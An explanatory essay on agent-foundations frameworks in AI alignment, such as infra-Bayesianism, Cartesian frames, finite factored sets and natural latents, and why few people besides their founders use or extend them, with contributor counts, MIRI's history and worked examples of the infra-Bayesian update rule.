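# Why theoretical frameworks in AI alignment stay tied to their founders

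## Agent-theory frameworks in alignment and who made them

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want. Agent foundations, a small branch of it, uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions towards some end, whether a person, a company or a machine. Researchers ask what it takes for a system to have beliefs or goals, how it should reason about a world that contains it, and when it can trust a more intelligent successor. They work mostly with definitions and proofs, and hope that clear answers will later help engineers make powerful systems safe.

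Work of this kind can produce separate theorems, each with its own definitions. Some researchers also want a framework, a set of definitions, notation and theorems meant to serve as a common language for many questions about agents. They think the field lacks good terms for asking its questions, and that a theorem about "agents" may concern the wrong thing if nobody can say what an agent is. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) recommended one such framework to philosophers on the ground that a new vocabulary often opens up new areas of enquiry. A theorem is still valuable if only one other person ever needs it, but a framework can't serve as a common language unless other researchers adopt it.

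### Four frameworks

Infra-Bayesianism concerns learning in a world too complicated for the learner to model perfectly. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and updates them on evidence, and the usual guarantees for such an agent assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) presented their alternative in August 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the fact that the world contains the agent and may contain more complex agents, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe the world perfectly. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For instance, "every second bit is 0" becomes the set of all probability distributions in which every second bit is 0. The agent then picks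 the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

A small game from the same post shows why plain sets of distributions are not enough. Someone flips a fair coin, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". Under rule A, the agent earns 1 for naming the face that came up and 0 otherwise. Under rule B, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, while on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which rule holds and has no probabilities for the two. Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average under A and 0.75 under B, while naming the true face earns 1 under A but only 0.25 under B. The worst-case average is higher for always saying "tails", so the agent should plan to do that.

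Now the coin lands heads. If the agent looks only at what is left to win, "heads" earns 1 or 0 and "tails" earns 0 or 1, and the reason for the plan disappears. To stay consistent with its earlier self, the agent must remember how much reward it had secured in the branch where the coin landed tails (0.5 under A, 0.25 under B). Kosoy and Appel therefore pair each measure with a number for the reward secured in branches that did not occur. A measure is like a probability distribution but need not add up to 1. The framework's central objects are sets of these pairs, which they call sa-measures in a version that also allows negative values. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in a mathematical wiki, notes that these sets extend the credal sets of imprecise probability, which are sets of candidate distributions. Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda.

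Cartesian frames, which deal with choice, came two months later. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, began posting them in October 2020, according to MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020). In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he criticized traditional models for taking the boundary between agent and environment as given and for fixing in advance how to divide the world into variables. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of states the environment might be in, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of action and state. It is a decision table, and one world can have many such tables, such as one for a corporation, one for its sales department, and one for a single clerk.

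Much of the framework's power comes from the maps between tables. Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine a driver who can take the seaside road, which is good in sun and bad in rain, or the highway, which is the same in any weather. She then discovers a third road through the countryside. A map carries her old options forward into the new table and the new table's weather states back into the old one, so that the outcomes agree. These maps make it possible to define exactly when one agent is a subagent of another, and the same definition covers a department within a firm and a person after she has committed to a course of action. Mathematicians already knew the tables as Chu spaces.

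Garrabrant's next framework, finite factored sets, is about time and causation. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose methods dominate causal inference, showed how to infer from statistics which variables influence which. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant objected that Pearl's method starts with a list of variables somebody has already chosen, and asked whether one can infer the order of events in time without such a list. The answer is of special interest to people who study agency. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan gave the example of chess, where a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences the opponent's.

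The central object in Garrabrant's theory is a finite set together with a factorisation, meaning a collection of ways to divide the set such that one part from each division always picks out exactly one element. For example, the questions "is it less than 2?" and "is it even?" factorise the set of numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, because each pair of answers picks out exactly one number. Whether the two answers agree depends on both factors, so in the theory that question comes later than either of them. The main theorem connects this structure to data by equating conditional orthogonality, a property of the factorisation, with conditional independence in every probability distribution on the factored set. The object was new enough that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for the number of factorisations of a set of each size until 30 April 2021.

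Natural latents, a framework by John Wentworth and David Lorell, concerns when an agent can be sure that a concept in its own model of the world corresponds to something in the different model of another agent that predicts the world equally well. Concepts here are latent variables, quantities that a model posits without observing them directly. A latent over several observables is natural if the observables are independent once one knows it, and if one can recover it from the observables even when some are missing. For example, the bias of a coin is roughly natural over two long runs of flips, because either run alone reveals it and nothing else connects the runs. *Natural Latents* (2025) contains the central result, that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a latent can be translated. The guarantee holds only in principle, because two agents who want to talk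 must still find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

### Degrees of uptake

Each of the four frameworks has one or two founders, the people who originated it. Infra-Bayesianism has two founders, Kosoy, who supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel, who wrote them up and filled in the proofs. Founder dependence means that work on a framework would nearly stop if its founders stopped. The remedy is uptake, which means that other people use, extend or teach the framework. Uptake comes in degrees that are easy to confuse.

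People may read about a theory without doing anything more with it. The founding post on infra-Bayesianism drew 62 comments, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index, but a thread that busy can still lead to no further work. A stronger sign of interest is someone other than the founders explaining the theory, as Brittany Gelb did in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. A note on the original sequence now directs newcomers to her introduction instead. Detailed criticism takes at least as much learning as explaining a theory, and infra-Bayesianism received a long critical review on LessWrong in February 2023.

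People use a framework when they apply its definitions to a question of their own. For example, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), which comes from outside Garrabrant's circle of co-authors, bases its model of agents on Cartesian frames because they formally separate the agent from its environment while still treating the agent as part of the world. People extend a framework when they add definitions or theorems to it. Garrabrant's 2021 paper left the theory of infinite factored sets for later, so anyone who worked it out would be extending the framework. An outside contributor is someone who publishes such an extension without being a founder or a founder's employee or mentee.

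The ranking is rough, since a good critic may understand a theory better than a casual user does. Some cases also fall between degrees. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild did not found Cartesian frames, but the paper they wrote with Garrabrant presents part of what he had already posted, mainly so that philosophers can use it, so it is closer to explanation than to extension. Use and extension matter most for founder dependence, because even a theory with many good introductions depends on its inventor to grow if no one else proves anything new.

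### Paradigms and the lack of one

Researchers often explain this by calling the field preparadigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who used "paradigm" to mean the basic theories, sense of which problems deserve work, and standards for a solution that members of a mature field share. This agreement lets scientists get on with solving puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. A preparadigmatic field lacks it. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, applies the word to its own field in a short definition titled *Pre-paradigmatic*, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

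Readers of an alignment forum often look at the author's name first and infer from it which school of thought a post belongs to. By contrast, in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a trained reader can tell where a new paper fits without looking at the author's name, because results come in a few familiar kinds.

Some people in alignment object to describing the field in Kuhn's vocabulary. Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, where rivals can disagree about what progress even means. Alignment aims to build a very capable AI system that is good for humanity, and the critics think its researchers mostly agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it. On this view, the Apollo programme is a better model than the Copernican revolution. The critics add that Kuhn's ideas rest on his own case studies, with little systematic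 evidence since, and that theories of artificial agents may end up more like biology, with its many particular mechanisms, than like physics, with its compact laws.

This objection is strongest when "preparadigmatic" is applied to alignment as a whole. The label fits agent foundations better, because researchers there disagree even about the meaning of basic terms, and Dovetail describes many of its own research problems as searches for definitions. But the label explains little about why few people besides the founders use the field's frameworks. "Preparadigmatic" means that researchers lack shared concepts and methods, and this pattern of use is one form of that lack, so something else must cause it.

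### MIRI, the original home

Three of the four frameworks came from people at MIRI or affiliated with it. Garrabrant was on its staff, and Kosoy was a research associate there when she appeared on AXRP (2021). According to a strategy update by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the group turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on a more engineering-heavy line of research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, judged that this research had largely failed.

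Garrabrant divides the same history into Yudkowsky's era from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. He says the researchers changed almost completely at each transition. He estimates that an average of about four people at MIRI worked publicly on agent foundations over a decade. He thinks all three groups still sought a general theory of agency, because anyone who thinks hard about these matters will arrive at it. Wentworth disagrees, and thinks such a theory was in the background for most of MIRI's history and seldom the main aim.

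Garrabrant's era began in the same year that MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere, so Cartesian frames and finite factored sets came from a small team that was no longer the organisation's priority. Tiling, the question of when an agent will preserve its important properties as it modifies itself, dates from MIRI's earlier years, yet Abram Demski, a later member of the team, still described it in 2024 as his main research programme. This suggests that a topic can survive a change of staff more easily than a whole formal language can.

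By then MIRI no longer hosted its agent foundations team. Its leaders had grown pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy their top priority, as MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained. Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. Management had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI did not base the decision on the quality of the research. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations, an employee speaking in a personal capacity called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many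 of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency. This is an insider's opinion, and the employee did not name any of the ideas.

The researchers scattered. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. More than a month after losing his post, he had no funding and asked readers to support him through monthly donations. Allies of the team looked for a new institution. In a comment on the June newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong, one of them reported that AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, had applied for money on behalf of several former members and received relatively little. The commenter said the most likely arrangement was still for each researcher to apply alone.

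## How many people work on each framework

After MIRI's agent foundations team broke up in 2024, each framework's future depended on who kept working on it. Nobody keeps a list of these people. The closest substitute is LessWrong's topic tags, which users add to posts by hand. Readers can use the names on the tagged posts to separate founders from everyone else. But the posts include interviews, job advertisements and passing mentions as well as theorems, so the number of posts means little until someone sorts them.

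### Infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong

A copy of LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism index from 26 May 2026 lists 69 posts. Appel wrote 12 of them alone and Kosoy 7. Brittany Gelb, whose introduction newcomers now start with, wrote 9, and 22 other people wrote 32. The other 9 are joint posts, whose authors the index doesn't name. One of these is the founding post by Appel and Kosoy, and another, from April 2025, announces a paper that is almost certainly theirs too. The founders therefore wrote at least 21 posts, a little under a third.

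Most of the writing about infra-Bayesianism appears to come from people other than its founders, but sorting the posts by the content their titles indicate changes that impression.

| Authors | New results (at most) | Separate proof sections | Explanation and commentary | Criticism | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel or Kosoy alone | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gelb | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
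| 22 other single authors | 10 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| Joint posts | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Other single authors produced at most ten new results, since that count includes every post whose title suggests that the author worked something out. Only four of the ten titles mention infra-Bayesian ideas. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions, the framework's basic objects, with causal abstractions. In 2024 a user called Yegreg applied quantum mechanics to infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. A few months later hannagabor published a post on "infra-Bayesian haggling". In 2025 Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Two years earlier, David Matolcsi had argued that the theory leads to a problematic "monotonicity principle".

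Gelb's nine posts explain existing theory, and she credits the theorems in her proof sections to Appel and Kosoy. Writing out a full proof can take as much skill as finding a small result, so explaining the theory is hard to separate from extending it here, but the ideas are still the founders'. The "other" column lists posts that only touch on the theory, such as Eric Raymond's essay on the history of rationalism, which has by far the highest score on the index.

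Of the 22 other single authors, only three have posts from more than one calendar year: ViktoriaMalyasova, Yegreg and the podcaster Daniel Filan. Gelb's posts all date from 2025. People evidently become interested in infra-Bayesianism, write one or two things about it, and move on.

An index also doesn't record who taught or employed an author. Matolcsi, who wrote four of the posts, came to the theory through a three-and-a-half-month fellowship at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. His mentor was Kosoy, so he counts as a founder's mentee. Yegreg's earlier post came out of a research sprint in the same programme. Sorting the rest into outsiders and mentees would require each author's career history, and some of them use pseudonyms.

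Matolcsi also made the best-known remark about this community's size. In February 2023 he reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the founding sequence of posts, and he did not claim to be one of them. A reader who could name Kosoy and Appel asked who the third was. The figure is second-hand and concerns posts whose notation the founders have since abandoned, and people can contribute to part of a theory without understanding all of it. But the figure is consistent with Matolcsi's own account, in which he wrote that basically only two people had worked on the theory for a few years. He thought the output impressive for so small a team.

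### Papers

The last post under a founder's name alone dates from October 2024, when Kosoy shared a set of video lectures. The work continued, but the founders had begun to write for learning theorists, who study mathematically how well a system can learn from data. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew out of a master's thesis and later appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) went to the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025, and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) went there in 2026. Referees from outside alignment have therefore judged the work, and a forum index does not record these readers.

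The newest paper in this line of work includes an author new to it. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the outcome of each choice. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis gives each arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. The learner tries to minimize its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. Earlier work had shown that regret could be kept low but left open how much computing this takes.

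Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with a fast algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that several small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. Vinayak Pathak is a new co-author, but he belongs to CORAL, Kosoy's own research group, so he does not count here as an outside contributor. Kosoy is an author of all four papers.

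The clearest case of work by outsiders appeared in May 2026. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Neither founder is among the paper's fifteen authors. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored the group through SPAR, another mentoring programme.

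An infradistribution is generally an infinite set, which no program can store. Aryal and colleagues noticed that only certain corners of the set affect the agent's decisions, much as a polygon's corners determine its shape. Updating on evidence maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the agent can store a short list of corners and update each one. When they gave this agent only ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, its choices exactly matched those of a standard Bayesian agent in four test problems.

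They then tested it on a choice between two arms in worlds that might be safe or risky. In risky worlds, the arm that gives a reward more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent that gave a risky world a probability of 1%, when the true figure was 99%, had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent, which assigned no probability to whether the world was risky and planned for the worst case, had a rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. Where 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

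The workshop paper uses infra-Bayesianism but does not extend it. It describes its agent as a proof of concept for problems with few outcomes and no changing state. Still, it shows that people can learn enough of the theory to build something with it under a mentor who did not found it. It also shows that a headcount can be misleading, since this one paper adds fifteen people to the count for infra-Bayesianism, while the four papers by the founders and Pathak add three in total.

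### The other three frameworks

Finite factored sets have gone further than infra-Bayesianism in one respect, because several people besides the theory's founder, Garrabrant, have written about it. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index had 27 posts in May 2025. Garrabrant wrote nine alone and one with Rob Bensinger. Matthias Mayer wrote four, Filan three and J Bostock two, and eight others wrote one each.

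Some of these posts extend the theory. Garrabrant's 2021 paper dealt only with finite sets. Appel posted on countably infinite sets in September 2021, and in late 2023 Mayer posted a version of the fundamental theorem for measurable spaces, which include continuous quantities. Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, from December 2022, explains the theory and has a higher score on the index than Garrabrant's main post.

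Mayer and Wache both later became Garrabrant's co-authors. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) offered the theory as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows between variables that Pearl's method uses. They argued that factored spaces can also represent variables that are fully determined by others, such as the total of several numbers, and so can connect different levels of abstraction. Their main theorem is the counterpart of Garrabrant's 2021 theorem, with orthogonality replaced by a property they call structural independence.

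The 2021 paper had one author and this one has six, the largest growth visible in any of the four frameworks. But four of the six, including Mayer and Wache, gave MIRI as an affiliation, while Leon Lang was at the University of Amsterdam. People joined the work largely through the institute that employed the theory's founder, and MIRI had already let the team go by the time the paper appeared. The index has changed little since. In LessWrong's copy of April 2026, only one of the fifteen posts ranked most relevant was not there a year earlier.

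The people working on natural latents are harder to count because no index covers that topic alone. Natural latents are part of the wider natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index had 81 posts in February 2026, of which Wentworth wrote 13 alone and Thane Ruthenis 9. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea also has 13, but he labelled nine of them as links to other people's research, mostly on brains and neural networks. Only five titles contain the words "natural latents", and all five are joint posts. The paper *Natural Latents* has only the two founders as authors.

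Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people work on natural abstractions. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. The wide range shows how uncertain such counts are, even for a small topic. The entry's listed outputs include Eisenstat's "condensation", which he presents as a theory of concepts in its own right, and the 2024 paper on factored space models, which he co-authored. Someone drawn to the question behind natural latents may thus develop their own theory, which helps the field but doesn't add users to the original framework.

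The known work on Cartesian frames is little more than Garrabrant's posts, his paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, and the outside paper on simulated optimizers. More uses may well exist, since philosophers and computer scientists have no reason to tag their papers on a forum.

The four communities also overlap, so adding up the names for each framework would count some people more than once. Appel founded one framework and extended another. Wentworth offered $500 in 2023 to anyone who could explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Filan has posts on all three indexes.

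### What the counts miss

Hand-made indexes have gaps. Kosoy's long statement of the learning-theoretic agenda, one of the central documents, appeared in April 2023, but LessWrong's log of tags shows that a user added it to the infra-Bayesianism index only in May 2024. The paper by Aryal and colleagues was not in the index in May 2026.

Names also change. None of the four learning-theory papers has "infra-Bayesian" in its title, and Kosoy's "imprecise bandits" have since become "robust bandits", so a reader who searches for the original name will undercount the founders' papers. People outside alignment may also reach similar ideas without using the framework. In a 2026 paper, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David study questions that can have several correct answers, where the learner must guess any one of them. Kosoy and Pathak describe this paper as modelling the same situation as their own work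 in a different kind of learning problem, but a count of contributors to infra-Bayesianism would not include its three authors.

Some help doesn't lead to authorship. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy thanks Shay Moran for suggesting two approaches. Kosoy and Pathak also had help from AI systems. They proved most of the hardness results and a first, weaker regret bound themselves, using GPT models to find relevant literature. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which improved the bound. Over a million rounds, the first bound allows regret on the order of 10,000 and the improved one on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If AI help becomes common, a framework may receive much more work without gaining any people. It would grow faster but depend just as much on its founder, who would still choose the questions.

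Missing papers make a community look smaller than it is, while passing mentions and single posts make it look larger. Neither error changes the main finding for infra-Bayesianism, which is that many people have written about it, fifteen have used it in a program, and the published theorems come from Kosoy, Appel and one member of Kosoy's group.

### The truck factor

Software developers measure a similar risk with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave a project before the work stalled because nobody remaining understood enough of it. The name comes from a joke about people being hit by a truck. A project with a truck factor of one depends on a single person. Developers can estimate the number from the project's history, which records who wrote each file. They count how many of the most productive authors they would have to remove, one at a time, before more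 than half the files had no remaining author who knew them well.

The same method works crudely on papers, with the four learning-theory papers treated as the files. Without Kosoy, two of the four have no author left, which is exactly half. Without Kosoy and Appel, three have none, so the truck factor is two. This calculation treats co-authors as interchangeable, but most of the ideas were Kosoy's, so losing her would probably matter more than it suggests. For factored sets, the answer depends on the paper. Garrabrant wrote the 2021 paper alone, but five other people should know the 2024 version well.

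The comparison with software is limited because software breaks without maintenance when the systems around it change, while a proof stays valid after its author has left, and a stranger can pick it up decades later. An abandoned theory does stop growing, and it loses the people who know which of its ideas are promising. Founder dependence also concerns whether anyone would carry on the work, whereas the truck factor measures only who could. Mayer or Wache might understand factored spaces perfectly and still take a job in something else.

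### A model of recruitment

A reader who is to become a lasting contributor must pass four steps. They must judge the framework worth learning, then learn it, then find a problem in it that they can work on, and then find someone to pay them to stay. Suppose that 100 people read a founding post, that 30% of them judge the theory worth learning, that 20% of those manage to learn it, that 30% of those find a problem, and that 30% of those find money. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They leave 30 people after the first step, 6 after the second and 1.8 after the third, and at the end

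100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54 contributors.

None of these rates is absurdly low, yet together they give the framework only about half a new contributor for every hundred readers. Doubling any one of them, perhaps through a much better textbook or twice as many grants, would raise that figure to only 1.08, while doubling all four would raise it to 8.64. A single remedy can therefore help and still disappoint its advocates. The lowest rate leaves the most room for improvement. If everyone who tried to learn the theory succeeded, the total would rise to 2.7, whereas removing any other single obstacle would raise it only to 1.8. The following sections discuss each step, beginning with learning and leaving until later the judgement of whether a framework is worth the effort.

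Luck also matters when the numbers are this small. If each of the 100 readers independently has about a 0.54% chance of becoming a contributor, the probability that none of them does is about 58%. If that chance doubles, the probability is still about 34%. Even if two frameworks have equally good notation and funding, one could easily end up with two outside contributors and the other with none, so a difference that small between, say, natural latents and finite factored sets is weak evidence about their merits.

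Real careers do not always follow the order in the model. Matolcsi got his place with Kosoy when he knew almost nothing about infra-Bayesianism, so he had support before he learned the framework. After three months of study he concluded that a better theory of idealised agents would probably not help much with real AI systems, and he planned to look at other approaches first. This was his second judgement of the framework, and he could make it only after doing most of the work of learning it.

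The steps also affect one another. A contributor who writes a clear introduction makes later readers more likely to learn the theory, and one who publishes an open question gives them something to work on. The first few recruits therefore matter more than their number suggests, and a framework that gets none depends on its founders for all of these improvements.

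## Notation, prerequisites and unwritten knowledge

Many people have given up on infra-Bayesianism after deciding it was worth learning, and they usually blame the mathematics. The coin game from the founding post is a good test of how much mathematics the theory needs, because working through it takes only multiplication and addition.

### The coin game in numbers

In the game, the agent sees a coin and names a face without knowing whether rule A (COPY in Kosoy and Appel's terms) or rule B (REVERSE HEADS) determines its reward. Its best plan is to say "tails" every time.

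Once the coin lands heads, though, saying "heads" earns 1 under A and 0 under B, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. An agent that looks only at these rewards and assumes the worst case expects 0 either way, so the two answers tie.

Kosoy and Appel's update also counts the branch that did not happen. The agent halves any reward on heads, because heads had a probability of 0.5, and then adds the reward it had already secured on tails (0.5 under A, 0.25 under B).

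| Answer on heads | Under rule A | Under rule B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Tails" now wins. The two worst cases equal the scores of the complete plans before the flip, so the agent ranks the options the same way before and after seeing the coin. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency.

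Each rule therefore needs a number alongside its measure. After the update, the measure's total weight is 0.5, the probability of heads. The weight matters because hypotheses differ in how well they predicted the evidence. In another of Kosoy and Appel's examples, one hypothesis gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. An agent that updates each separately forgets that the first gave the observation fifty times the probability.

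Weights without the extra number would make matters worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that option X would now earn 0.5 under the good predictor P and 0.2 under the bad predictor Q, while option Y would earn 0.1 under P and 0.9 under Q. After weighting by 0.5 for P and 0.01 for Q, X scores 0.25 and 0.002, and Y scores 0.05 and 0.009. A worst-case agent picks Y, because both options score lowest under Q, the hypothesis that the evidence counts against. Now suppose the agent had secured an average reward of 0.6 in all the other branches, which adds 0.3 under P and 0.594 under Q. X then scores 0.55 and 0.596, Y scores 0.35 and 0.603, and the agent sensibly picks X.

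An agent could avoid all this by choosing a complete plan at the start and never updating. The pairs are for agents that decide as they go but still want their actions to match the best plan.

### What else the reader has to learn

Most of the difficulty comes after the pairs are introduced. Kosoy and Appel also allow measures with negative parts, as long as the number in the pair is large enough to offset them. They did this to make it easier to tell when two different sets of pairs always lead to the same decisions. They compared these measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but never in final results.

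Kosoy and Appel also stopped describing beliefs as sets of environments, because different sets can represent the same belief. Suppose an agent has two actions, and in one possible environment the outcome is always 0 while in another it is always 1. In a third environment, action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 leads to outcome 1. Whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves like one of the other two, so adding it to the set doesn't change the belief. To avoid this redundancy, they use belief functions, which take a policy and return the set of results it could lead to.

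If the agent may go on acting forever, there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and a set of measures over them must meet extra conditions before it is certain to contain a worst case. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised in early 2022 for someone to explain the theory better. He listed topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as the main mathematics involved, with knowledge of reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. The theory also has its own vocabulary, which includes infradistributions, infrakernels, and causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses.

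Much of this is avoidable for small problems. With finitely many outcomes, a measure is just a list of numbers, and linear algebra can replace most of the functional analysis needed in the general case. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built, which stores a short list of corners, relies on the same simplification. Gelb uses ordinary sets of distributions in the central part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to keep the mathematics simple.

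In a comment on Demski's post, one of the founders wrote that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule, and that it was unclear how general infradistributions had to be. The early work on learning suggested a kind even narrower than plain sets of distributions, while physicalism worked better with a broader kind. Kosoy's later bandit papers use sets of distributions with no extra number attached. The 2020 posts therefore put the most general version of the theory first, and readers interested only in learning had to work through formalism that the later papers mostly omit.

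### What learners have reported

Demski had talked with several people who "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He thought the theory very promising and had worked carefully through the first three posts, returning to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas in his own research when they seemed relevant. He was a professional researcher in agent foundations, so a weak background or lack of interest can't explain his difficulty.

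Other reports come from people with less mathematics. One reader knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and in topology had not got past the definition of an open set. They guessed that the theory keeps a set of probability distributions, discards any that the evidence rules out, and chooses by the lowest expected value among the rest. They suspected this was wrong but could not say why, and asked whether learning topology and measure theory was the only way to find out.

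The coin game is enough to answer that question, without either subject. The reader had described the update that makes "heads" and "tails" tie at 0, which leaves out the reward from the other branch. This reader didn't need the prerequisites to understand the central idea, only someone to point out the right example, which was in the founding post under a heading about sa-measures.

David Matolcsi, who had trained in pure mathematics, had far more help, but after three and a half months with Kosoy answering his questions, he wrote that he was nowhere near understanding the theory in detail. He had chosen infra-Bayesianism because it was the alignment approach closest to his training, and had met other mathematicians who chose it for the same reason. He came to regret starting with the formalism, and advised newcomers to first try to solve the underlying problems in their own way. He thought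 even an unsuccessful attempt would help them see what the definitions were for.

He also had doubts about the theory itself, which probably affected how long he was willing to persist. The same goes for another mathematician who replied to Demski. This person had also given up on the posts, and said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. When a theory is hard to learn, people can't easily judge its value, so they have less reason to learn it. Even so, a reviewer on LessWrong called the founding sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020, "without actually understanding it".

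These accounts come from people who chose to comment, and nobody has surveyed readers more widely. Those who learned the theory without trouble had less reason to post about it, and the 2026 reinforcement learning paper had fifteen authors who evidently learned enough to write a program. But the complaints agree with one another and with what the founders have said since. In a note on the founding post, the founders say that it "uses obsolete notation" but contains some results that are not covered anywhere else. Anyone who learned the 2020 version therefore had to learn a second one to follow newer work, and people who start with the new version still have to go back to the old one for those results.

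Rewriting infra-Bayesianism has not removed the difficulty either. A comment on one later attempt, *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, refers readers who found it too hard or too technical to a more elementary companion piece.

### Known results under new names

The update rule in the coin game looks new because of its notation. In the discussion of Demski's post, one of the founders wrote that the correct rule had already appeared in a 1993 economics paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The founder considered two things new: the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and the consequences of that combination for decision theory and physicalism.

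Gilboa and Schmeidler studied people who face several possible probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains how they defined a family of update rules for such people. To compare two options after learning that an event has happened, the decision-maker fixes an outcome for the case in which it did not happen, attaches that outcome to both options, and asks which combination looked better beforehand. In the coin game, the fixed outcome is the reward for saying "tails" on tails. The comparison then gives 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same figures as before, without any measures or pairs.

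But the family contains many rules, and Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended a different one for a pessimist. It sets the outcome in the other branch to the best possible prize, as if the decision-maker were disappointed that the event had happened. In the coin game, this means a reward of 1 on tails under both rules, which adds 0.5 to every score. "Heads" then scores 1 and 0.5 and "tails" scores 0.5 and 1, so they tie again. So the founder is right that the idea was in the 1993 paper, but a reader who used the rule recommended there would get the coin game wrong.

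Economists have also argued for years over whether an update should respect earlier plans at all. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A cautious person is told that the share of red balls is between 1/4 and 5/12, and can bet on black or on red. If yellow also wins, red is the safe choice, because red and yellow together make up exactly 2/3 of the urn, while black and yellow might make up only 7/12.

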